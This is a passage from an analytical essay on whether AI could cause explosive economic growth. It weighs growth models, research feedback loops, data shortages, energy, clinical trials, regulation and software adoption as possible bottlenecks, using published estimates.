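| A handicap that grows by 30% with each doubling | 12, 12.5, 13.0, 13.5, 14.0 | no limit |

The last column shows whether progress is speeding up, though no real technology improves forever. With a constant handicap of 50 percent, the fifth doubling still takes less than half as long as the first. Only the growing handicap ends the acceleration, because it lengthens each doubling by more than the underlying progress shortens it.

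The same point in symbols uses A for the level of technology, h for the general speed of research, and ε for how strongly progress responds to the level already reached:

Progress per year = h × A^ε

The growth rate of A is then h × A^(ε − 1), which increases with A if ε is above 1 and decreases with A if ε is below 1. An obstacle that halves h halves the growth rate at every level of technology but does not change ε. In the table, ε is about 1.32, and the growing handicap lowers it to 0.94.

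To argue that a bottleneck will stop acceleration, a sceptic therefore has to show that it gets worse as AI improves, and fast enough to have that effect. A constant bottleneck can still cause a long delay. If it made every step take ten times as long, a five-year process would take fifty years, and a sceptic who predicted no explosive growth by 2033 would be right.

### The weak-link simulations

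Jones and Tonetti built the loop into a model of the whole economy, keeping the assumption that every task is essential. Firms give a task to machines when a machine's output per dollar is at least as high as a person's. If a worker costs $30 an hour and checks 20 invoices in that time, and a machine costs $12 an hour and checks 8, checking an invoice costs $1.50 either way, so the firm switches to the machine. Switching saves nothing at first, but the firm gains in later years because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

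The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks each year. Ideas also get harder to find, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same research budget produces only a quarter as many new ones. Research uses the same output as everything else, so automating production automates research too.

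Jones and Tonetti ran the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. The first is that AI continues the historical pattern of American private business, where machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. The second is that machines everywhere improve as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. In both, people improve by 0.5 percent a year and σ between tasks is 0.3.

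Past data don't reveal how the last few tasks will behave, so each version has three possible endings:

| Long-run ending | Share of income paid to machines | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do every task | rises to 100% | explodes |
| People always do about 3% of tasks | falls to zero | slows towards the rate at which people improve |
| The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there | settles at about 36% | explodes only if machines improve fast enough |

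In the March 2026 draft, if historical trends continue, growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as computers did, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

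These numbers have changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend and had no fast version. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast version reaches 13 percent by 2040. That change matters for the dispute with Moll and Imas, who call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a newer version of *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) on 23 November, so anyone quoting a figure should check which draft it comes from.

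The fast simulation's date of 2060 is better read as an explosion about forty years after machines across the economy start to improve like computers. The simulation begins around 2020, but machines had not started to improve that way by then, and its initial growth rate of 4.2 percent is about twice the actual American rate.

#### A loop close to the dividing line

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the loop with a single number:

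Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

Here λ is the response of discovery to research spending, φ is the effect of past ideas on new ones, θ_L and θ_K measure how much ideas improve people and machines, and s is the long-run share of income paid to machines. The formula applies when human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

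Φ is 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. The lower value implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent. The slow version therefore also ends in very fast growth, but the economy approaches it so gradually that growth looks ordinary for the next fifty years.

By the same formula, Φ would reach 1 if machines improved 3.9 points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. The historical estimate is far less precise than that, since halving the measured speed of automation cuts the minimum gap to 0.1. So the model can't reliably predict whether growth eventually explodes. Its more robust result is that weak links slow the early acceleration, even when the loop is strong.

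If past trends continue, the three endings will also look the same for about 75 years. Growth statistics would not show in time whether some tasks will always need people, so finding out requires studying the tasks themselves.

Jones concludes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will be delayed. He writes in a journal article, available in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), that growth might exceed 5 percent a year once those links are automated. He joined Anthropic in June but finished the article before the company first approached him.

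### The critics' premises

The most detailed criticism is Dominic Coey's post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, which responds to the January draft. He calls the model a reasonable account of past automation but doubts that it describes AI.

One of his objections is that companies would aim research at the weak links. The historical speed of automation already reflects that incentive, so the objection matters only if AI makes companies better at targeting those links.

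There is also a theoretical reason to expect firms to invest too little in weak links. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy where production generates the data that trains machines. When tasks are strong complements, firms in the model direct capital toward weak links, but they put too little into the tasks with the least data because they ignore the value of that data to everyone else.

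Coey's next objection is that the model has only one stock of ideas. In the model, a better AI system speeds up research only by raising national output, some of which then pays for more research. In reality, an AI company can use a better system for AI research the same day. This is his strongest point, because a feedback loop inside a laboratory avoids the wait for factories and machines that slows a loop through the whole economy.

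He also doubts that parameters fitted to the past will still hold with AI. He suggests that AI may help scientists combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better directions, which would raise λ. The March draft already sets λ to 1, its usual maximum, so raising λ would make little difference there. Raising φ could matter a great deal, since an increase from −2 to about −1.85 is enough to bring Φ to 1, and an increase to −1 gives a Φ of about 1.4.

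A larger Φ doesn't guarantee an early explosion, though. The fast version has a Φ of about 2, and the explosion still takes forty years. For critics who expect explosive growth by 2040 to be right, tasks would also have to shift to machines much sooner than they do in either version.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It argues that AI became general-purpose about ten years ago, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the effect. Jones and Tonetti's estimates partly support this. In private business, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate averaged 1.6 percent in retail, but in software it rose substantially and passed 4 percent. How soon automation speeds up in shops and on building sites depends largely on robots.

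Coey suggests two further changes to the model. It could treat digital workers as a separate input that grows with investment in AI, and it could let people and machines do the weak-link tasks together. Digital workers would change the result only if they can do tasks that the model's machines cannot, since the model already lets firms build as many machines as they can afford. Joint work could help even where full automation fails, because better tools would let people do the remaining tasks faster.

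Jones and Tonetti addressed part of this criticism in their March draft, though they may not have meant it as a reply. The draft came out 18 days after Coey's post. It added the fast version, which drops the assumption that the future resembles the average past, but kept the single stock of ideas. Jones accepts that the eventual effects will probably be very large, and says that a change that takes 30 years instead of 5 can still be big.

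Coey concedes that rejecting a model requires offering a better one. In April 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek published a model with several kinds of research. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, their model allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Two papers from the autumn apply similar reasoning to the feedback loop inside AI companies.

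### The loop inside AI research

In Cunningham and colleagues' September paper, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find further improvements. Each link in this loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent, and the loop's strength is the product of these elasticities. If a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.4 percent, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if this strength, multiplied by the return to research effort, exceeds 1.

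They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the index's response to efficiency at 6.5. The remaining link, from capability to research productivity, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher would therefore have to make a company's research about 15 percent more productive.

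The actual figure has been about 9 percent at most. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain, or about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

On these figures the loop has a strength of about 0.6, so progress would fade without more chips and people. But different estimates could easily reverse this conclusion. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as one cited estimate suggests, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the loop exceeds it. However, research inputs may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

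Cunningham and colleagues also expect each new gain in AI capability to help research more than earlier gains did, so a loop strength below 1 over the past two years doesn't rule out a value above 1 soon. A strength above 1 can still produce just a temporary spurt if AI improves only some of the algorithms that matter.

Revenue from more capable AI creates further feedback loops because it buys chips and data for the next system. These loops add to the one inside the laboratory, so if that one has a strength of 0.6, they would need to contribute only 0.4 to bring the total to 1. They are slower because a company has to sell a product and build data centres before it can train the next system. The result could still be a takeoff, though it would no longer be a software intelligence explosion.

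An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. In that case, growth statistics might change little even as AI research sped up sharply.

#### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

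Tadepalli's October paper divides the loop differently, into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks from a given stock of chips. A laboratory needs both to keep improving, as an example with his formula shows. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI equivalent to another 1,000, AI can do half of the tasks, and σ between tasks is 0.5.

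| Change | Research capacity, in human researchers |
|---|---|
| None | 364 |
| AI becomes 100 times as efficient | 400 |
| AI can do 99% of tasks | 1,100 |
| Both | about 92,600 |

Greater efficiency alone achieves little because people still have to do the other half of the work. The gains from greater capability alone also stall, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. The laboratory's research capacity can never exceed that of its people and AI combined, which is 1,100 in this example.

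A software intelligence explosion requires each kind of progress to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios, and both must exceed 1:

- Efficiency ratio = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs
- Capability ratio = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs)

His central estimate of the efficiency ratio is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability ratio is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations. In another 37 percent, only capability improves fast enough, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only span the published evidence.

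The capability estimate depends on a bold extrapolation. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from the distribution of METR's task lengths that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. At this pace, five doublings would take less than two years and leave about 1 percent of the work that only humans can do today.

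Real research probably contains more long and vague projects than METR's 96 tasks, for which people could record completion times. But even the least favourable task distribution in Tadepalli's range gives a capability ratio of about 1.4 if his other estimates hold, so the conclusion that efficiency is the tighter limit is more secure than the 60 percent figure.

Neither ratio includes the general productivity of research, the number of human researchers or the number of chips. In this model, a laboratory that always had half as many chips would take longer to reach each level of AI, but its progress would still accelerate if both ratios exceed 1. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of that could be more serious.

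### Shortages of data

Data are a good test of this reasoning, because AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human work that may run out or lose its relevance. In a 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson looked for data shortages that could stop a software intelligence explosion and was sceptical that any would. But he thinks a lack of data could significantly delay its start, because few records show researchers using good judgement.

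The first obstacle Davidson describes during the explosion is a "paradigm tax". AI systems will initially match human researchers partly by learning from millions of posts and programs about today's methods. When AI invents new methods, no such posts or programs will exist for them. AI could write them, but that would take resources. He expects this to slow progress until AI learns new concepts from few examples, after which the tax disappears.

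The other obstacle is data quality. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, and they build exercises from software that people wrote. AI itself will have to produce any data that is better than what people can produce, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual. Each improvement will then take more effort than it did when companies could draw on human expertise.

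Davidson argues that a lack of human data would not stop the acceleration either. Suppose AI would otherwise take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat better, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. If the lack of data makes both steps 50 percent longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months. Human data are missing from both steps, so he sees no reason for the slowdown to be larger at the second. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion.

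Even if human data is equally absent at both stages, replacing it may take more resources at the later one. Where a computer can check answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, AI can generate harder problems and keep the correct solutions, so the resources needed may stay roughly constant. But judging a research plan can take months of experiments. If better AI needs examples from ever longer projects, the lack of human data becomes a greater handicap.

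The handicap must grow more to stop a strong acceleration than a weak one. In Davidson's example, it would have to quadruple between the two steps to cancel the acceleration. But with Tadepalli's central efficiency ratio of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency takes at most about 4 percent less time than the previous one, so a handicap that grew by 5 percent per doubling would stop the acceleration. Davidson's argument is therefore convincing only if the underlying acceleration is strong.

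He offers one piece of evidence that the handicap is small. Training data have already come close to the best human quality in many areas, and progress there has plausibly not slowed. But companies have been spending far more on data. Mercor, which supplies work by experts, reportedly had annual revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026. Progress may have kept up only because companies spent more on each improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data. Spending figures for several generations of models would show whether the cost of a given improvement is rising.

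A reader commenting on Davidson's article raises a different possibility, that acceleration cannot begin until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. On this view, research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and a system that needs thousands of examples will always be behind. Davidson expects AI to compensate with speed and numbers. If the reader is right, the paradigm tax could prevent the rapid progress that Davidson expects to remove it.

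Davidson concedes that a related obstacle "could very plausibly block" the explosion. Some new algorithms work better only when companies also train larger models. If holding training computing power constant would halve the rate of progress, it would also halve the efficiency ratio. Tadepalli lists earlier central estimates of similar ratios, ranging from 0.83 to 1.89, and halving any of these puts it below 1. Davidson reasonably classifies this obstacle as a shortage of computing power, so his conclusion about data is weak evidence about whether the explosion would happen.

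#### Data for the rest of the economy

After an explosion, AI would still need to learn thousands of ordinary jobs. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. The larger uncertainty is whether companies would share these records, since their data often protect them from competitors. He expects AI companies to pay for the data or to train separate systems that only the data's owner can use. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

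Davidson also gives an example in which payment fails to get companies to share their data. Three suppliers to the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third would take $4 because it controlled the scarce input. An equal split of the $9 would give each supplier only $3, so each would rather hold out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. If it is common, a shortage of data could persist in some industries long after AI could have learned the work.

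## Energy, trials, regulation and adoption put to the tests

Sceptics most often name energy, clinical trials, regulation and slow adoption as the obstacles. The tests from growth diagnostics apply to all four. How large is the limit, and when would it start to bind? Does it show up in prices or queues? What happened when it loosened, and who is paying to get round it?

### Energy

Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* compares four possible limits on AI by estimating the largest training run each would allow. The binding limit is the one that allows the smallest run. For electricity, chips and data, the paper estimates how much a single company could get by 2030 and how large a training run that amount would support. The fourth limit is latency. Training consists of many successive steps, delays inside the computer set a minimum time for each step, and the whole run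 has to finish within months.

The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

| Limit | What one company could get by 2030 | Largest training run (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 1,000 to 100,000 |
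| Chips | 20 to 400 million (in units of one 2024 chip) | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion word fragments | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | – | 150,000 to 5 million |

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI expected the capacity of American data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Of that, 60 would go to other uses and 30 to AI. The leading company might hold a third of the AI capacity and use 80 percent of its share for one training run, or about 8 gigawatts. If training runs kept growing at their historical rate, the largest in 2030 would need about 6.

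Electricity was therefore likely to be the first constraint, but not by much. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chip supply would allow a training run 45,000 times the size of GPT-4, compared with 10,000 times for electricity. With training runs growing fourfold a year, unlimited electricity would have allowed only about 13 more months of growth before chips became the limit, just as technicians became the limit in the battery laboratory after it bought a second furnace.

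A binding limit on electricity would also slow growth without stopping it. Epoch AI projects that the power available to AI will grow by 47 percent a year and that chips will become 28 percent more efficient each year. Together, these would let training runs grow about 1.9-fold a year instead of fourfold. If the leading company could get only 2 gigawatts in 2030, its largest run would be a tenth of the trend size for that year. At 1.9-fold growth, the company would reach the 2030 trend size about three and a half years late.

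#### What has happened since 2024

Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI projected. Its 2024 figures imply about 6.5 gigawatts of American AI capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total then at about 30 gigawatts. If half of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI assumed in a separate analysis, American capacity was about 15 gigawatts, more than twice the projection. Even a third would be well above the projection, though the two figures may define capacity differently.

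In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the largest training runs can keep growing at their old pace of fourfold a year only if companies make them longer or give them a rising share of total capacity. Still, capacity would be growing more slowly if there were a severe shortage of electricity.

Epoch AI has become less worried about power. In April 2025 it calculated that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, and it thought companies were more likely to run short of power than of chips or capital, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By December 2025 it was arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects growth to continue, though it still lists energy among the credible reasons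 for a slowdown. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by contrast, describes a severe near-term shortage.

Forecasts of how much electricity data centres will use don't settle whether there will be a shortage, because they assume that somebody will supply the electricity. People often quote them as evidence of a shortage anyway. Fortune (2026) cites a projection by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres will use nearly 12 percent of American electricity by 2030. *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute puts the share at 9 to 17 percent, and that the institute's estimates are about 60 percent higher than two years earlier.

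Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* compares demand with supply, which is more useful. It projects a share of about 9 percent and finds that planned power plants are sufficient in theory. But data centres may take nearly half of the new capacity, leaving little to spare if electric cars or factories need more than expected.

#### Prices and queues

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. The standard AI chip of 2024 cost about $30,000 and needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres paid, electricity for a year of continuous use costs about $1,300. If the chip lasts four years, it costs $7,500 a year, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 15 percent.

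Epoch AI also calculated that paying for all the gas-fired power plants AI companies needed, including carbon capture equipment, would add about 20 percent to the cost of chips in 2024 and 40 percent by 2030. The percentage rises because each dollar will then buy chips that use twice as much power. With a fixed budget, a 40 percent surcharge makes a training run 29 percent smaller. At fourfold annual growth, training runs would make up that loss in three months.

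AI companies should therefore be willing to pay several times the normal price for electricity. That makes the price a poor guide to scarcity, and waiting times and order backlogs are more informative. In 2024, new power plants in the United States waited about five years on average for a connection to the grid, and a new transmission line took about ten years. The Star-Telegram, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that gas turbines are arriving several years late and that the backlog of orders for transformers has grown by at least 30 percent. Transformer prices are about 1.5 times their 2020 level.

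These delays postpone new capacity more than they limit how much the country can eventually build. According to Fortune, the body that monitors the North American grid expects peak summer demand to grow by more than 224 gigawatts over ten years. The United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, so an expansion of this size has a precedent.

Economists disagree about whether energy or hardware has limited AI more. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that AI systems produced about 125 word fragments per person per day in 2024, when the energy supply could have supported 44,500. It concludes that installing hardware was the binding constraint. *Power Couple?* (2026) starts from the view that electricity has become a binding constraint on innovation. Both could be partly right, because a company can't use a chip until a building with a power connection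 is ready for it. Individual sites can wait years for that connection even when the country has plenty of energy.

Efficiency gains might also ease the shortage. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, describes how demand from data centres grew by 24 percent between 2005 and 2010 and then levelled off, largely because computing and cooling improved. But Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that much of the earlier gain came from moving work out of inefficient company data centres into modern ones. AI companies already use modern ones, so they can't repeat that gain.

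#### Ways round the grid, and local opposition

Companies are paying to get around the grid. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania. Two utilities challenged the deal, arguing that it avoided the shared costs of the grid. TrendForce reports that in March 2026 seven technology companies pledged to build or buy the new generation their data centres need and to pay for grid upgrades. They will have to pay even if they use less power than planned.

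A company can also spread one training run across several sites and draw power from several regional grids. Google reportedly did this with its Gemini Ultra model. Epoch AI estimated that coordinating sites along an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre would add only about a tenth of a second to each training step.

Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. Data Center Watch tracks such disputes, and its *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of $200 billion for 9 gigawatts, $130 billion corresponds to about 6 gigawatts, or more if the project values leave out the chips. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

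The fall doesn't necessarily mean that resistance is fading. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that New York has launched a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres, and that in most states at least one city or county has moved to pause construction. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that adopt restrictions before anybody has proposed a project. If developers avoid these places, the projects they would have proposed there are never counted as blocked. On the other hand, the count includes delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, and a developer turned away by one county may build in another.

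Electricity is likely to become a bottleneck when a single training run needs more than about 8 gigawatts, which would happen around 2030 if the historical trend continues. Grid connections and permits already delay individual projects, but the 2026 figures don't show that energy limits AI's total growth today.

### Clinical trials

Drug development is the standard example of work that thinking alone can't speed up. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly published a widely used breakdown of the process in 2010, with spending figures that include the cost of failed drugs.

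| Stage | Years | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, up to a candidate ready for safety tests | 4.5 | 25% |
| Safety tests in laboratories and animals | 1 | 7% |
| Clinical trials in people | 6.5 | 63% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 5% |

Discovery accounts for a third of the time and a quarter of the cost of developing a new drug. If AI made discovery instant and free, a new drug would still take nine years, and the same budget would pay for about a third more drugs.

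For example, Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, acts on and to design the molecule. The company took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a candidate for safety tests, which it announced in February 2021. A trial in 71 patients later gave encouraging results over 12 weeks. The first patient in the large Phase 3 trial received a dose on 9 September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

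On that schedule, rentosertib will have taken between eight and a half and ten years to go from candidate to approval, about the same as the nine years in Paul's breakdown. AI seems to have saved around three years of discovery and no time afterwards. One drug from a young company is weak evidence, since a shortage of money may have caused some of the delay. But neither more money nor cleverer researchers could remove all of it, because Phase 3 trials for this disease usually measure how much lung capacity patients lose over a year.

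A long delay doesn't by itself limit how many drugs arrive each year. If ten times as many good candidates entered trials in 2027, ten times as many new drugs could come out in the mid-2030s, provided hospitals could run ten times as many trials. That would take many more doctors, nurses and willing patients, and for rare diseases there may not be enough patients.

#### Better candidates

AI could help more by choosing drugs that work. In Paul's figures, only 34 percent of drugs pass Phase 2, where researchers first test whether a drug works, using a moderate number of patients. If AI doubled this rate, companies would pay for far fewer failures, and the same budget would produce about 50 percent more approved drugs. Early results don't show such an improvement. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs did unusually well in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but only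 about 40 percent had passed Phase 2, in a very small sample.

If the number of Phase 3 trials stayed fixed, choosing perfectly which drugs to test would raise approvals by at most 60 percent, because companies currently run about 1.6 of these trials for each approved drug. Larger gains would require smaller or shorter trials. Drugs with larger effects can be tested in smaller trials, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. If a drug's effect were twice as large, a trial that would otherwise need 1,000 patients would need only about 250.

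Researchers have also found ways to shorten trials. Early trials of HIV drugs waited for patients to fall ill or die. In the 1990s researchers learned that the amount of virus in the blood predicts how the disease will progress, so later trials could get an answer in months instead of years. Optimists expect AI to replace waiting in similar ways. But for many other diseases nobody has found a reliable early sign, and proving that a sign is reliable takes long trials.

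Testing currently limits how quickly new medicines become available. A drug that AI discovers today would probably reach patients around 2035, too late to affect the 2033 bet on growth.

### Regulation

On medicines, Cowen blames the speed of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This combines the time the agency takes to review an application with the evidence it requires before a company can apply. The review is the smaller part, since review and launch together take one and a half of the thirteen and a half years in Paul's breakdown.

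Review time has a market price, which is unusual for a regulation. The FDA gives vouchers to companies that develop drugs for certain neglected or rare diseases. A voucher lowers the target review time for another drug from ten months to six, and companies can sell it. The usual price has been around $100 million, or $25 million for each month saved, though AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015. So review time is a binding constraint for the companies that buy vouchers. The price probably overstates the benefit to society, because some of the value to the buyer comes from reaching the market before a competitor.

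Drug review has also sped up enough to test whether it was the main limit on new medicines. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the typical review of a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. If review had been the main limit, approvals should have risen and stayed high. They jumped to 53 in 1996 as the agency cleared its backlog, but were back to 24 by 2001, almost the same as in 1993. Faster review brought drugs to patients sooner but did not lead to a lasting increase in the number approved.

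These fees also weaken the claim that the FDA would be overwhelmed if AI produced many more drugs. A company now pays more than $4 million for a full application. If applications increased tenfold, so would the agency's fee income, although hiring and training reviewers would take time.

#### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence of what happens when almost everybody wants a quick approval. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, took about four years. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 to emergency authorisation in the United States.

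| Step | Days | Main reason for the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | Earlier research on related viruses |
| Making the first doses and starting tests in people | 63 | An existing method of production |
| Early trials, until Phase 3 began | 133 | Overlapping phases |
| Phase 3, until the application | 126 | 30,000 volunteers and a fast-spreading epidemic |
| Emergency review | 18 | Early access to data and a lower standard than for a full licence |

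Part of the gain came from changes in the rules. Regulators advised companies throughout and read results as they came in. They also accepted less evidence than usual. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine received emergency authorisation in December 2020 and a full licence in August 2021, so the emergency route brought it into use about eight months earlier.

Money and parallel work saved more time, though their effects are hard to separate. A drug company normally finishes one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020 governments took over much of that risk. The American government gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development, then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses months before anybody knew whether the vaccine worked. Moderna could start its large trial and build up production while the early trials were still running. This made sense in a pandemic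 that was costing trillions of dollars. For an ordinary drug, the expected waste would usually exceed the benefit of finishing early.

Some steps did not speed up. Volunteers still had to wait 28 days between Moderna's two doses. The FDA required Moderna to follow half of the participants for at least two months after the second dose to check for side effects. Moderna also had to wait for enough participants to catch the disease. In the main analysis, 185 people had fallen ill in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group. If infections had been a tenth as common, Moderna would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. Zika vaccine developers had this problem when that epidemic faded in 2017.

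Researchers could have shortened the wait by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, and thousands of people offered to take part. British researchers infected the first volunteers in such a study in March 2021, when several countries were already vaccinating the public. Caution about an unusual kind of trial may have caused a delay that neither money nor parallel work could make up.

Delivery was slow too. By the end of 2020, about 2.8 million Americans had received a dose, against a government target of 20 million. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose.

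Designing the vaccine took only two days, so using AI to design it faster would have saved almost no time. The emergency review took only 18 days, so abolishing it would also have saved little. Trials took about three quarters of the time. Rules about evidence accounted for some of that, but even without a regulator, doctors and patients would have wanted to know whether the vaccine was safe.

FDA review is already a bottleneck for individual drugs, delaying them by months. But it has not been shown that regulation in general would hold back AI-driven growth. To show that, a sceptic would need to identify rules that cover a large part of the economy and estimate how much output would rise if governments relaxed them.

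### Adoption

Software is the best place to study adoption because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. A programmer writes lines of code, records them in small changes called commits, and then submits a pull request, which asks colleagues to check a set of changes and add it to the product. The team later publishes a release that customers can use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through these stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared the two groups over the next 30 weeks. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, to agents that work alongside the developer or alone.

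| Increase after adopting | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together, the tools raised commits by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. People often become more active when they try any new tool, so Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis with two tools that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 percent, far less than the agents did. The effect on releases grew gradually, so it might be larger after a year or two.

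They explain the pattern with a chain of CES functions. Each stage combines the previous stage's output, which has a weight of three quarters, with human work. The best fit to the autocomplete data gives a σ of 0.25. By the ceiling formula, unlimited output at one stage then raises the next by at most 59 percent. The gain shrinks at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases, so unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

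Autocomplete had already achieved that much, and in this model even infinitely fast code-writing would have added almost nothing more. But agents raised releases by 20 percent, which suggests that they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck has been moving as the tools improve. The estimate of σ deserves little weight, because it comes from fitting two numbers to five data points and assumes that every stage works the same way. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised.

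#### Who uses the new software

An increase in software releases doesn't necessarily mean an increase in useful products. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. But when Demirer and colleagues measured use over each app's first three months, they found that downloads had not risen with the number of new apps on Android or Chrome. Neither had ratings on Apple's store, where they couldn't observe downloads.

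This could mean that consumers have little demand for more software, that the extra apps are poor, or that people have trouble finding the good ones. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. They do rule out that people are switching to new apps that suit them better, because the share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent during 2025.

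That conclusion seems too strong. If the store received 40,000 new apps in one month and 60,000 in a later one, 8,400 apps from each month would reach ten ratings. If the later month had more than 60,000, the number of apps with an audience would have grown even as their share fell. Still, counting uploads is clearly misleading. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) notes that anybody can upload a trivial Python package, and instead measures how often developers update the 15,000 most downloaded ones.

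The results also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which no app store records.

#### One company's target

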